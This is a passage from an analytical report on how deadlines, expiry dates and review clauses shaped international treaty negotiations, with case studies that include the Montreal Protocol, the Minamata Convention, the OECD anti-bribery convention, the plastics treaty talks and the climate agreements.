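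Most of the agreements also provide a way out before they expire. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, finds that 70 percent of the sample have a withdrawal clause, which lets a state leave. Some of these and some other agreements, 19 percent of the sample in total, have an escape clause, which lets a state suspend its duties in difficult circumstances and remain a member. Only 13 of the 234 agreements have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no expiry date.

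Withdrawal clauses usually require advance notice. Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied these notice periods in 86 agreements in *Exit, No Exit*. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that four months is at the 28th percentile of those periods, so roughly seven in ten agreements require at least that long. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains why withdrawal clauses might attract members. A government can join knowing that it may leave if circumstances change, while a long notice period protects it from a sudden exit by others.

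An expiry date is a normal feature of a treaty and does not mean that its members lack commitment. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected their exports to grow. Koremenos argues that they could settle only because the agreement would expire and they could bargain again. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Counting each expired agreement as a failure would overlook more than twenty years of cooperation.

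The sample also supports Koremenos's prediction that governments limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure how it will work out. About 60 percent of the agreements involved high uncertainty of this kind. Separate teams recorded the problem each agreement addressed and the provisions it contained, so that one judgment would not influence the other. But if governments choose expiry dates to suit the problem, treaties with expiry dates also differ in other ways from those without them, so the date's own effect is hard to measure.

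The sample includes only binding agreements, not voluntary codes. The counts show that governments often accept expiry dates in treaties, but they don't measure how often a sunset clause in a voluntary code leads to a treaty.

### How long negotiations take

Fearon's model implies that governments will spend less time bargaining over short-lived agreements. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of agreements. Those without an expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term.

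The result fits the model, but part of the difference may come from the kinds of agreement involved. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan concluded four limited agreements on the sale of surplus American farm products. Officials renewing such a deal can start from the last text and adjust the quantities. A permanent treaty on a new subject would probably take longer to negotiate, even if an expiry date were added. Negotiators in a hurry may also choose a short term because it lets them postpone a dispute. In that case, the hurry explains both the expiry date and the quick agreement.

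The length of negotiations also varies with who makes the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, talks were longer on security and shorter on other subjects. An organization may save governments time on a technical question by drafting a shared text to work from. On security issues such as weapons, governments may be less willing to let an outside body frame the issue, though they may also turn to an organization because the subject is already difficult.

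*Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks took longer when more countries took part. Trade talks vary widely in length. India and Sri Lanka completed an agreement in 1998 after 26 days, while the World Trade Organization's Doha round had lasted more than a decade by 2012 and showed no sign of ending. An average from such different talks would be a poor guide for setting a deadline, and so would talks between two neighbors if a body expects a hundred or more states to attend.

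### The talks that left no treaty

Researchers who start from a list of treaties cannot calculate how often deadlines succeed, because the list omits talks that failed. Suppose a dataset contains 90 treaties, 30 from talks with a deadline and 60 from talks without one. The same 30 treaties could have come from 40 talks with a deadline, a success rate of 75 percent, or from 300, a rate of only 10 percent. If governments began 120 talks without a deadline, half of those succeeded, so deadlines would look very helpful in the first case and very harmful in the second.

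The same gap distorts comparisons of speed. If talks with a two-year deadline end permanently when time runs out, every treaty they produce will have taken under two years. A researcher who studied only completed treaties would conclude that deadlines make negotiations faster, even if most of the talks had collapsed.

The statistical method in the trade study could handle part of this problem. It estimates how a feature of the talks changes the chance that they will conclude in the next period, if they have not concluded already. Medical researchers use such models to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The same models could include talks that are still under way, but only if somebody has recorded them. The 88 regional agreements do not include the Doha round, which prompted the study.

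A suitable dataset would select negotiating mandates without regard to whether they produced a treaty. For each mandate, it would record the deadline, any benchmark, the decision rule, the default outcome and every extension. It would then track adoption, ratification and entry into force, and note which important states stayed out. It would also need voluntary codes on similar problems that never received a mandate, because the decision to open talks may matter more than the deadline.

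*International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, by Gilligan and Simonelli, presents a database of 170 agreements that records how long negotiations lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states were involved. Like Koremenos's sample and the trade data, it leaves out negotiations that produced no agreement. Researchers could start adding these by searching UN resolutions and the decisions of bodies such as UNEP's Governing Council, although talks that governments abandoned before adopting a formal mandate would be harder to find.

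Even a complete list would not show whether deadlines caused the treaties, because governments may set firm deadlines mainly when they already expect to agree. The most useful cases would be those in which a body chose its deadline for an unrelated reason, such as when its next session was scheduled. Researchers could then compare similar talks that happened to get more or less time.

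## Negotiating deadlines that produced treaties

This section covers five negotiations that had deadlines and produced treaties, so it cannot show how often deadlines succeed. But the original decisions show how firmly governments committed themselves, and it is possible to trace what else changed before each deadline. On ozone and mercury, the same governments had failed to agree at an earlier conference or session, which makes it easier to identify what later led to agreement.

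### Ozone: a protocol "if possible in 1987"

In 1984, UNEP's Governing Council asked a working group to complete a convention on the ozone layer, as far as possible, in time for a conference in 1985. The group was also to keep drafting a possible protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, but it did not finish the protocol. The two sides in the negotiations each proposed controls they already had at home. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries had banned most CFC sprays and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community had capped its production capacity and proposed a cap for everyone.

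The 36 states that took part in the Vienna conference in March 1985 therefore adopted a convention with no limits on any gas, along with a resolution on negotiating a protocol. In the resolution, which appears in the conference's final act in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), the states authorized UNEP's Executive Director to convene a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". They also urged all states to control their CFC emissions voluntarily, "to the maximum extent practicable", until a protocol took effect.

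Although the deadline was very soft, governments met it, adopting the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999.

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1986, an association of American CFC producers and users accepted the idea of international limits, and DuPont, the largest producer, soon did too. Later that year, the US government proposed phasing out nearly all CFCs. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, but its discovery had made further delay harder to defend.

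The rest of the resolution may have mattered more than its target year, which does not explain why DuPont or the US government changed position. The conference had asked governments to sponsor a workshop on future CFC use and the costs of controlling it, and had told negotiators to take account of a new scientific assessment. Governments held workshops in 1986 and began formal talks only that December, nine months before Montreal. By then they had argued over the forecasts and costs at the workshops, where nobody had to defend a national position. The target year gave this work a deadline, but a protocol in 1988 would have satisfied the resolution almost as well.

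### Hazardous chemicals: early by one date, late by another

In the 1980s, companies often exported pesticides that their own governments had banned, including to countries that could do little to control their use. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, which Hough traces to the previous year's chemical plant disaster in Bhopal, India. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) followed with voluntary guidelines on trade in chemicals in 1987. In 1989, the two organizations added a prior informed consent procedure. Under this procedure, a government states whether it will accept future shipments of a listed chemical, and FAO and UNEP pass its answer to exporting countries.

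The Rotterdam Convention, which made this procedure binding, is often described as having beaten its deadline, but governments had promised less than a treaty by a fixed date. According to the convention's secretariat, the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for a binding instrument by 2000, and negotiators finished two years early. In the United Nations' *Chapter 19*, the part of the summit's action programme on toxic chemicals, governments aimed for full participation in the procedure "by the year 2000, as feasible", including "possible mandatory applications" through binding instruments. They also invited UNEP, FAO and other organizations to consider working toward such instruments. If every country had joined the voluntary procedure by 2000, governments could reasonably have claimed to have met the target.

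The negotiators had a different deadline, which they missed. In May 1995, UNEP's Governing Council authorized it to open talks jointly with FAO by January 1996 and requested a conference to adopt the treaty, "preferably not later than early 1997" (UNEP, 1995). Some observers already doubted this timetable. That March, *Hope for export bans on dangerous pesticides* (1995), an article in the Australian newspaper Green Left, reported that many delegates were likely to push for a wider treaty that would ban some exports altogether.

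The talks opened two months late, in March 1996. In February 1997, the Council extended the target for the conference to the end of that year, but negotiators missed that too. They finished the text on 14 March 1998, and governments adopted it in Rotterdam on 10 September. This was more than a year before the Rio date but about a year and a half after the Council's original one. A researcher could count the negotiation as a success or a failure, depending on which target date they used.

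The delegates finally came under pressure at the last session. The *Summary report, 9–14 March 1998* (1998) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, says the chair opened the session by announcing that there was neither time nor money for another before the conference. Delegates then worked through the evenings and into Saturday. The Council had moved the earlier dates at little cost, but another session would have needed money that nobody had offered. This fits bargaining theory's prediction that a deadline has force only if extending it is expensive.

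The delegates succeeded partly because they had set themselves a modest task. Some FAO members had wanted a broad treaty on managing chemicals, but in October 1996 FAO's Council could not agree to widen the mandate. The final text went little further than the voluntary procedure. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, one delegate from a developing country called it only "the best they could get", while one from a developed country would have preferred an even narrower text. The European Community had already put the voluntary rules into its own law in 1992, so the treaty required little change from some of the main exporters. Governments left the elimination of the most persistent chemicals to separate talks due to open that June.

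Between 1989 and 1998, no powerful government had to reverse its position. States had been following the voluntary procedure for years, and the treaty mostly turned an existing practice into a duty. During the long wait for ratifications, governments adjusted the procedure to match the treaty and kept using it until the treaty took effect in February 2004. *The Rotterdam Convention*, a summary from GRID-Arendal, an environmental information center in Norway, records that the voluntary procedure ended exactly two years later. The binding rules were already in operation, so its end put no pressure on anyone to negotiate.

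### Mercury: the same question at four sessions

Mercury can travel long distances through the air and accumulate in fish and other animals, so countries receive pollution they did not produce. *From Arctic Science to International Law* (2018) identifies research on mercury's effects in the Arctic as the main force behind the Minamata Convention. After UNEP published a global assessment in 2002, Norway wanted to propose a binding agreement to UNEP's Governing Council. *The Minamata Convention*, an article on the treaty's origins, recounts that Norway was not a Council member in 2003, so it needed a member to co-sponsor the proposal and turned to Switzerland.

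The Council chose a non-binding program instead and returned to the question at each of its next three regular sessions, held two years apart. In 2005, it again did not open treaty talks and left the 2007 session to consider "a full range of options" (quoted in European Commission, 2008), from voluntary partnerships to a binding instrument. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, blamed the US government in *United States Blocks Mandatory Agreement on Cleaning Up World Mercury Pollution* (2005). Governments still disagreed in 2007. They expanded the partnerships and set up a working group to meet twice and compare stronger voluntary measures with new or existing treaties.

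Some people understood this as a trial period. *Tackling global mercury pollution*, an article in the British trade magazine The Engineer, reported that after two years governments would consider whether the voluntary approach had worked or whether to begin treaty talks. But governments had not agreed on how far emissions must fall for the partnerships to count as a success. The working group could not settle the matter either, and sent the February 2009 session one binding option and three voluntary ones, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

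The deadlock ended within days of that session's opening in Nairobi. On the first day, less than a month into Barack Obama's presidency, an American official proposed a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *Obama administration proposes binding international mercury treaty* (2009). *Global treaty to control neurotoxin*, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, notes that the United States, China and India had previously sought voluntary reductions. Two days after the proposal, the three countries agreed to consider binding rules.

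NRDC, which had campaigned for the treaty, argued in *U.N. Reaches Landmark Agreement to Reduce Global Mercury Pollution* (2009) that the American reversal had also moved China and India. Andresen, Rosendal and Skjærseth (2013), in *Why negotiate a legally binding mercury convention?*, also credit UNEP's secretariat, which supplied new information on the problem's severity. The two explanations are compatible, but the secretariat had been supplying information for years, so the timing of the breakthrough suggests that the American reversal mattered more.

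In UNEP's *Decision 25/5* (2009), the Council opened treaty talks without concluding that the voluntary approach had failed. It praised the partnerships and asked governments and companies to expand their work. The comparison of options had let governments debate the choice, but an American election decided it.

The review date still made some difference. Because the question was already on the agenda and the working group had outlined a binding option, governments could agree on a treaty mandate in five days once the American position changed. Otherwise they might have asked for a study first and waited for the next regular session, in 2011. The two earlier reviews had offered the same opportunity, but neither produced a treaty mandate while the United States, the most powerful opponent, was against one.

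The Council asked a negotiating committee to start work on the treaty in 2010, "with the goal of completing it" before the Council's regular session in 2013. The committee agreed on a text in January 2013, about a month before that session, which suggests that negotiators took the deadline seriously. The Council set the deadline by its own calendar, not by an estimate of how long the talks would need. Researchers could learn from deadlines set this way if they had enough cases.

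The negotiators also had a mandate designed to make agreement easier. It allowed the treaty to mix binding and voluntary measures, give countries discretion over some duties and phase in others. India, China and Indonesia had argued that unintentional mercury emissions, such as those from burning coal, did not need binding rules. The final treaty covers these emissions, but each country can choose from several kinds of control for existing plants and has up to ten years to apply them. Governments adopted the Minamata Convention, named after a Japanese town poisoned by mercury from a chemical factory, in October 2013. It entered into force in August 2017 and had 153 parties by November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

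### Foreign bribery: six months to write a convention

In 1977, the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Few other countries followed, and some let companies deduct such bribes from their taxes. American firms complained that they were losing contracts, so their government pressed for common rules at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich, exporting countries. In May 1994, the members adopted a non-binding recommendation to act against foreign bribery. In April 1996, they adopted another on the tax deductions, and a month later their ministers committed to making foreign bribery a crime.

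OECD members still disagreed about how to criminalise foreign bribery. France and Germany wanted a convention that would bind all the main exporters together. The US government wanted each country to change its own law quickly and suspected that treaty talks would become an excuse for delay. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Combating Bribery in International Business Transactions* (1997), adopted on 23 May, combined the two approaches. Members decided to open talks promptly on a convention, "to be open for signature by the end of 1997", and aimed for it to enter into force twelve months later. They also recommended that every member submit a bill to its legislature by 1 April 1998 and try to have it enacted by the end of that year.

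The second timetable made it less useful for a government to stall the convention, because it would still have faced a deadline for its own law. The recommendation was not binding, but a government that ignored it would have had to explain to the other members why it was breaking a promise its ministers had made twice.

Members had also settled much of the content before they set the date. The annex to the recommendation defined the offense and the officials it covered, and stated that local custom was no excuse. It also dealt with jurisdiction, penalties and legal cooperation between governments. The negotiators had seven months left to turn a few pages of agreed principles into treaty language, and they did not need to decide whether bribery should be a crime.

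Even so, the outcome was uncertain. A minister from one of the member countries wrote in the Indian newspaper Business Standard (1997) that the end-of-year deadline had seemed attainable after the first round of talks in July, but expressed distress at what had happened since. Negotiators met again in October and November, and adopted the convention on 21 November. Thirty-three countries signed it on 17 December, two weeks before the deadline.

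Of the five cases, this is probably the one where a deadline sped up drafting the most. Such a treaty could easily have taken two or three years, and at least one influential government had insisted on the timetable because it expected others to stall. But the deadline was set only after a long American campaign, and after ministers had accepted the central duty. If the OECD had set an equally short deadline in 1994, when members had agreed only on a general recommendation, they would probably have missed it.

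The negotiators wrote the timetable into the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention. It would enter into force once five of the ten largest exporters had ratified it, provided they accounted for at least 60 percent of the ten countries' combined exports. If that had not happened by the end of 1998, any two countries that had ratified could put it into force between themselves. The convention took effect under the main rule on 15 February 1999, six weeks after the target date.

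### High seas biodiversity: a date for deciding

About two thirds of the ocean lies beyond any country's jurisdiction. From 2004, a UN working group discussed how to protect life there, but its members could not agree whether a new treaty was necessary. Most developing countries and the European Union favored one. The United States, Russia and Japan were among those that resisted, partly because they thought existing bodies could protect marine life.

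When governments met again in Rio in June 2012, they put off the disagreement by setting a date for resolving it. Paragraph 162 of their declaration, which a later United Nations report on the working group restates, committed them to address the issue "before the end of the sixty-ninth session" of the UN General Assembly, in September 2015, including by deciding whether to develop an international instrument. Governments could have met this commitment by deciding against a treaty.

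The General Assembly then asked the working group to make recommendations on the scope, parameters and feasibility of an instrument (ABlawg, a University of Calgary law blog, 2015). The group met three times between April 2014 and January 2015. At the last meeting, delegates negotiated into the early hours of Saturday before agreeing by consensus to recommend a binding treaty (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2015). The Assembly accepted the recommendation on 19 June 2015, about three months before the deadline set at Rio, in its resolution *Development of an international legally binding instrument under the United Nations Convention* (UN General Assembly, 2015).

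An outside cause is harder to find in this case. There was no discovery comparable to the ozone hole between 2012 and 2015, and the United States had the same president throughout. Several reluctant governments were still resisting at the final meeting. The working group could not extend its deadline, because heads of state and government had set it. If the group had made no recommendation, the dispute would have moved to the Assembly, where supporters of a treaty had a large majority and could have called a vote.

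The deadline therefore seems to have changed what some governments did, but it required little of them, since they could accept talks without accepting any particular rule. The resolution also provided that a new treaty should not undermine existing bodies, such as regional fisheries organizations, and it postponed the formal negotiating conference. A preparatory committee would first discuss the treaty's contents in 2016 and 2017 and report back by the end of 2017, according to the United Nations' *Countries to Begin Development in 2016 of International Agreement*.

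The Assembly set no comparable deadline for finishing the treaty. In December 2017, it scheduled four negotiating sessions through the first half of 2020 and asked delegates to produce a text as soon as possible. The pandemic delayed the fourth session until March 2022. The Assembly then added a fifth, which delegates suspended in August 2022 without agreement. They resumed it in February 2023 and settled the text on 4 March, after negotiating through the last night and a day past the scheduled end. They formally adopted the treaty on 19 June 2023, exactly eight years after the Assembly decided to develop one.

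The subject was also difficult. The negotiators had to agree on marine protected areas, environmental impact assessments and how to share the profits from genetic material found in the sea, the question that most divided rich and poor countries. A firm deadline might have saved a year or two, or it might have produced a treaty that left out the genetic material. The treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026, after sixty states ratified it.

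### How long each step took

The first column of figures in the table gives the years from a voluntary instrument or pledge to the decision that opened treaty talks or called for a treaty. The second gives the years from that decision to the adoption of the treaty text.

| Treaty | Starting point | To mandate | To adoption | To entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Request to control CFCs, March 1985 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
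| Rotterdam Convention | Voluntary consent procedure, 1989 | About 6 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Minamata Convention | Decision for voluntary action, February 2005 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| OECD anti-bribery convention | Recommendation, May 1994 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| High seas treaty | Pledge to decide, June 2012 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 |

The starting points are partly a matter of choice, so they are less reliable than the dates of adoption and entry into force. The first interval for the high seas treaty would lengthen to more than ten years if counted from the creation of the UN working group in 2004. The first interval for the mercury treaty would be six years instead of four if counted from the first mercury program in 2003.

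Drafting took from six months, for the OECD talks, to eight years, for the high seas talks, but the two differed in many ways that could affect speed. The OECD talks involved 34 countries with similar economies, dealt with one offense and had an agreed outline. The high seas talks were open to all UN members, covered several subjects and had no completion date. The Basel Convention took only 21 months, so a short timetable can work even in a large UN negotiation. However, the Basel negotiators put off their hardest question, and the Rotterdam negotiators left theirs to another treaty.

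Governments had an incentive to ask for little in the mandates as well. Only the OECD decision specified both a firm date for the treaty and a target for its entry into force. The ozone and chemicals mandates used the qualifiers "if possible" and "preferably", and the mercury mandate set a goal. Diplomats may choose such wording because some governments would object to anything firmer, or because they are fairly confident of success and see no need to argue about it. One can therefore infer little from the wording about how likely a treaty is. For example, the ozone mandate was the weakest of all, but governments still agreed the protocol on time.

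The OECD convention and the Montreal Protocol entered into force fastest, each in less than a year and a half, and both had a date for entry into force. OECD ministers had aimed for the end of 1998, and the protocol's text set 1 January 1989, provided that enough countries had ratified by then. The other three mandates had no such date, which could mean that deadlines for ratification are useful and that negotiators neglect them.

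The number of ratifications required is a simpler explanation. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven, from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's CFC consumption, and the OECD convention needed five large exporters. The Rotterdam and Minamata conventions each needed fifty, and the high seas treaty needed sixty. In the two fast cases, the few governments that had to ratify also wanted their competitors bound as soon as possible, because companies that had stopped paying bribes or selling CFCs would otherwise lose business to those that had not.

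## Negotiating deadlines that were missed

When governments miss a deadline, they can extend the talks, settle for a weaker text, or schedule another discussion of whether to negotiate. The cases below, on forests, competition policy, plastics, pandemics, the climate and nuclear weapons, include all three responses. The climate and nuclear cases are the most useful for judging deadlines, because the same governments in the same institutions met some dates and missed others.

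### Forests: five years to consider a mandate

At the Earth Summit in 1992, industrialized countries wanted a forest treaty, but many developing countries saw it as a threat to their control over their land. Governments settled for a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. Two UN bodies continued the discussion from 1995 to 2000 and made more than 270 proposals for action, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 May 2005* (2005). The Bulletin reported at the time that delegates at the last session argued for hours over a binding instrument before reaching a compromise at 6 a.m. on a Saturday.

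The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) put the compromise into a resolution that October. No state asked for a vote, according to the UN library's summary of the resolution, ECOSOC's *Report on the 4th session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000). The resolution set up the United Nations Forum on Forests and gave it five years for a very limited task. According to the Forum's *Report on the organizational and first sessions* (2001), the Forum was to consider recommending "the parameters of a mandate for developing a legal framework". It could meet this deadline just by discussing the question. ECOSOC and the General Assembly would each have to agree to any recommendation before treaty talks could open.

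The five years ended at the Forum's session in New York in May 2005. The European Union, Canada, Norway, South Korea and China favored a binding instrument, while the United States, Brazil and Nigeria opposed one. Brazil also rejected a voluntary code, which other delegations had offered as a compromise. European delegates arrived ready to abandon the Forum if they got nothing, and asked for measurable targets such as halving the rate of deforestation by 2015. They dropped the numerical targets in the hope of getting firm commitments with dates, but Brazil would accept "global goals" only if countries did not have to achieve them. Many developing countries also wanted new funds before they would commit to anything, while donors wanted commitments first.

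The United States asked to end the negotiations the day before the session closed, according to the website of Luxembourg's EU presidency (eu2005.lu, 2005). Delegates sent their unfinished draft to the next session. The organizers had scheduled a ministers' meeting in the final week as a deadline for the negotiators, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some delegates thought it only distracted them. The Bulletin also observed that every round of UN forest talks since 1990 had ended with an agreement to continue the talks.

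In 2006, Canada submitted an outline for a convention with a compliance system. The EU wanted governments to consider a treaty by 2015, with an interim review in 2011. Brazil proposed a voluntary "understanding" and a review in 2015, but did not mention a treaty. All three proposals are in the annex to ECOSOC's *Outcome of the sixth session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (2006). The resolution put off the treaty question until 2015 and asked the Forum to adopt a non-binding instrument in 2007, which it did.

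At the 2015 review, governments extended the arrangement to 2030. In ECOSOC's *International arrangement on forests beyond 2015* (2015), they renamed the 2007 text the "United Nations forest instrument" and confirmed that it was still voluntary. They also moved the target date for their shared goals, including reversing the loss of forest cover, from 2015 to 2030. The table shows that the promise to consider a treaty became weaker over the same period.

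| Decision | What governments agreed about a treaty | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | The Forum would consider the parameters of a mandate | 2005 |
| 2006 | Governments would consider a treaty among other options after a review | 2015 |
| 2015 | The Forum "could consider" a treaty among other options | 2024 |

No treaty talks followed the 2024 review either. The chair's draft resolution for that session (United Nations Forum on Forests, 2024) encouraged members to cooperate more closely, raise more money and submit voluntary reports. IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports that in 2026 the Forum discussed preparations for the final review, due in 2030. The Forum is also short of money after voluntary contributions to its trust fund fell by 53 percent in 2025.

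In the 2006 resolution, governments promised to consider "a full range of options", the same words they had used for mercury in 2005. They reviewed mercury every two years, which let them act soon after the United States reversed its position in 2009. If Brazil or the United States had changed its mind about forests that year, supporters of a treaty would have had to wait six years for the next review or persuade other governments to reopen the question early. But neither country seems to have been close to accepting a treaty, so more frequent reviews would probably have produced only more discussion.

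### Competition policy: nine reviews and no treaty

In the 1970s, developing countries wanted binding international rules against cartels and other abuses by multinational companies, but industrialized countries would accept only recommendations. The UN General Assembly adopted these in December 1980 as the Set of Multilaterally Agreed Equitable Principles and Rules for the Control of Restrictive Business Practices, usually called the UN Set. It includes a review clause, and governments have held a review conference about every five years since 1985. The ninth took place in July 2025, and the Set is still voluntary.

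Governments came closer to binding rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2001, its ministers agreed to open talks on competition after their next conference, provided that members first reached "explicit consensus" on how to conduct them. Members did not reach that consensus at the conference, held in Cancún in 2003, and dropped the subject the following year. By then, many developing countries had changed sides. They had wanted rules to restrain foreign companies, but the WTO proposals might have limited their freedom to favor domestic ones.

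The Set never promised a treaty, so its reviews did not miss a deadline in the strict sense, but they show that regular reviews can continue for decades without leading to binding rules. However, governments may also have needed a treaty less as time went on. Few developing countries had a competition law in 1980, whereas well over a hundred countries have one today, and the UN's trade and development body helped many of them draft it.

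### Plastics: a fifth session that did not end

In March 2022, the UN Environment Assembly, which had replaced UNEP's Governing Council, opened talks on a binding treaty to end plastic pollution. Its resolution called for an approach covering the full life cycle of plastics and set the "ambition" of finishing by the end of 2024. Negotiators planned five sessions, the same number the mercury treaty had needed.

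The committee suspended its fifth session, in Busan, South Korea, in early December 2024 without an agreed text. It resumed the session in Geneva in August 2025, but the talks failed again. Jendrischik (2026), in *Plastikabkommen*, identifies a proposed cap on plastic production as the main dispute. The committee met again in February 2026 to elect a new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano. Jennifer D. (2026), in *Traité plastique*, describes plans for an informal meeting in Nairobi that summer to revive the talks. Because the committee treated the meetings in Geneva as parts of its fifth session, it could continue past the deadline without asking the Environment Assembly for a new mandate.

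As of December 2026, governments plan to resume negotiations in Nairobi in March 2027. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, according to *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, and the EU has ruled out a treaty that deals only with waste. Both sides cite the 2022 mandate in support. Its phrase "full life cycle" suggests that production is included, but the mandate does not require the treaty to limit it.

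Cordano has written an "aid to negotiations" with optional wording for each article. The latest version includes options to exclude either plastic production or only the amount produced from the treaty. Environmental groups say this favors the oil producers, and they made a similar complaint about an earlier version in August, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). Cordano replies that everyone has to be able to accept the treaty, and told reporters in October that a deal in March was possible, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Delegates can reject any of the options, but Ocean Conservancy, one of the critics, expects them to work from this document in March, according to its press release *A Gut Punch*.

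Two more years of talks have not brought negotiators closer, which suggests that lack of time was not the only obstacle. The main concession now under discussion would go to the states that are content to have no treaty. Bargaining theory predicts such a concession when supporters want a deal more than their opponents do and the talks can continue indefinitely.

Supporters of a production limit often blame the lack of voting. The draft rules would allow a two-thirds vote if attempts at consensus failed, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others objected in 2023, and the committee has not settled the question. Voting might not be enough. More than 180 countries took part in Geneva, so if all of them voted, supporters would need more than 120 votes. Even then, the treaty would not bind the large producers that voted against it.

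### Pandemics: a treaty that nobody can sign yet

In December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate an agreement on preparing for future pandemics. The deadline was their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly, in May 2024. The member states left the legal form open, but the negotiators agreed in July 2022 that the agreement should be binding.

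The negotiators missed the deadline. Rich and poor countries disagreed most about what a country should get in return for sharing samples of a dangerous virus that companies use to develop vaccines. The Assembly gave the negotiators up to another year. The United States left the talks in January 2025, and the remaining countries finished a text that April. Slovakia called for a vote in committee, where 124 countries supported the agreement, none opposed it and 11 abstained. According to the WHO, the Assembly adopted it as a legally binding instrument the next day, 20 May 2025.

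The extension succeeded in producing a treaty, but the treaty did not settle the main dispute, which was over how to share pathogens and vaccines. Governments left that to an annex, due at the Assembly of May 2026, and decided that states could not sign the treaty until they had adopted the annex. They missed that date too. In July, they agreed that they needed more talks, according to the WHO (2026). The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, three years after the original deadline for the whole treaty.

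The latest talks show little sign of urgency. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 delegations were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, and that several agreed there was no reason to rush because so much was at stake. That month, one of the original agreement's architects warned about the risks of delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After two weeks of talks in November, a Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on pathogen sharing and on the benefits countries would get in return (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

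Governments had also put off the hardest question in the Basel Convention, whether to ban waste exports. But the rest of that convention could take effect without the ban, whereas no part of the Pandemic Agreement can take effect without its annex. This requirement lets developing countries keep more leverage, because wealthier ones cannot bring the other provisions into force and then lose interest in sharing vaccines. However, a dispute over the annex has held up the whole treaty.

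### Three climate mandates

Parties to the UN's 1992 climate convention have set a date for a new agreement three times. All three negotiations required consensus, because the parties have never agreed on voting rules.

In Berlin in April 1995, the parties to the UN climate convention called for "a protocol or another legal instrument" by their 1997 conference. It was meant to strengthen the duties of industrialized countries and add none for developing countries. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997, one day after the conference was due to end. The protocol set a binding emission limit for each industrialized country but left many of the rules, including those for emissions trading, to later talks that lasted until 2001.

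The negotiators in Kyoto met the deadline even though they knew the United States might not join. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that July against signing any agreement that exempted developing countries from new limits. The US government signed the protocol but never submitted it for ratification. The protocol took effect only in February 2005, after Russia ratified it.

The next mandate, adopted in Bali in December 2007, gave negotiators two years. This time, developing countries would also take action, but governments disagreed about how binding that action should be and whether a new treaty should replace Kyoto. They left both questions open by asking for an "agreed outcome" at Copenhagen in December 2009. About a month before the conference, leaders meeting in Singapore publicly accepted that it would produce a political agreement and that any treaty would come later.

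At Copenhagen, around two dozen leaders drafted a short accord, mostly on the last day. It included a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, a promise of climate finance and a system for countries to list their own pledges. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected, so the conference only "took note" of it and extended the talks for another year. At Cancún in 2010, the parties turned most of the accord into formal decisions. Bolivia objected again, but the chair ruled that one country could not veto a consensus.

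At Durban in December 2011, the parties set a 2015 deadline for negotiating a result that would apply to all countries and take the form of "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". India had resisted a commitment to a binding treaty, and delegates worked out the last phrase in a huddle on the conference floor. The parties adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, again one day late.

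The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but its legal form is looser than Kyoto's. A country must report on its progress and submit a national target, but has no legal duty to meet it. The US government could therefore join without asking the Senate, which would almost certainly have refused. Countries had also been preparing their targets since 2013, and more than 180 had announced one by the time of the conference. The negotiators did not have to divide a global limit on emissions among countries, which had been one of the hardest problems before Copenhagen.

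All three mandates had a clear date, so the date alone cannot explain why Bali's failed. Durban's timetable was twice as long as Bali's, which probably helped, but Berlin's was only eight months longer than Bali's. A better explanation is that governments at Berlin had already decided who would take on new duties. By 2015, governments had also found what they lacked in 2009, a form of commitment that both the United States and China could accept, and the two countries had announced their targets together in November 2014.

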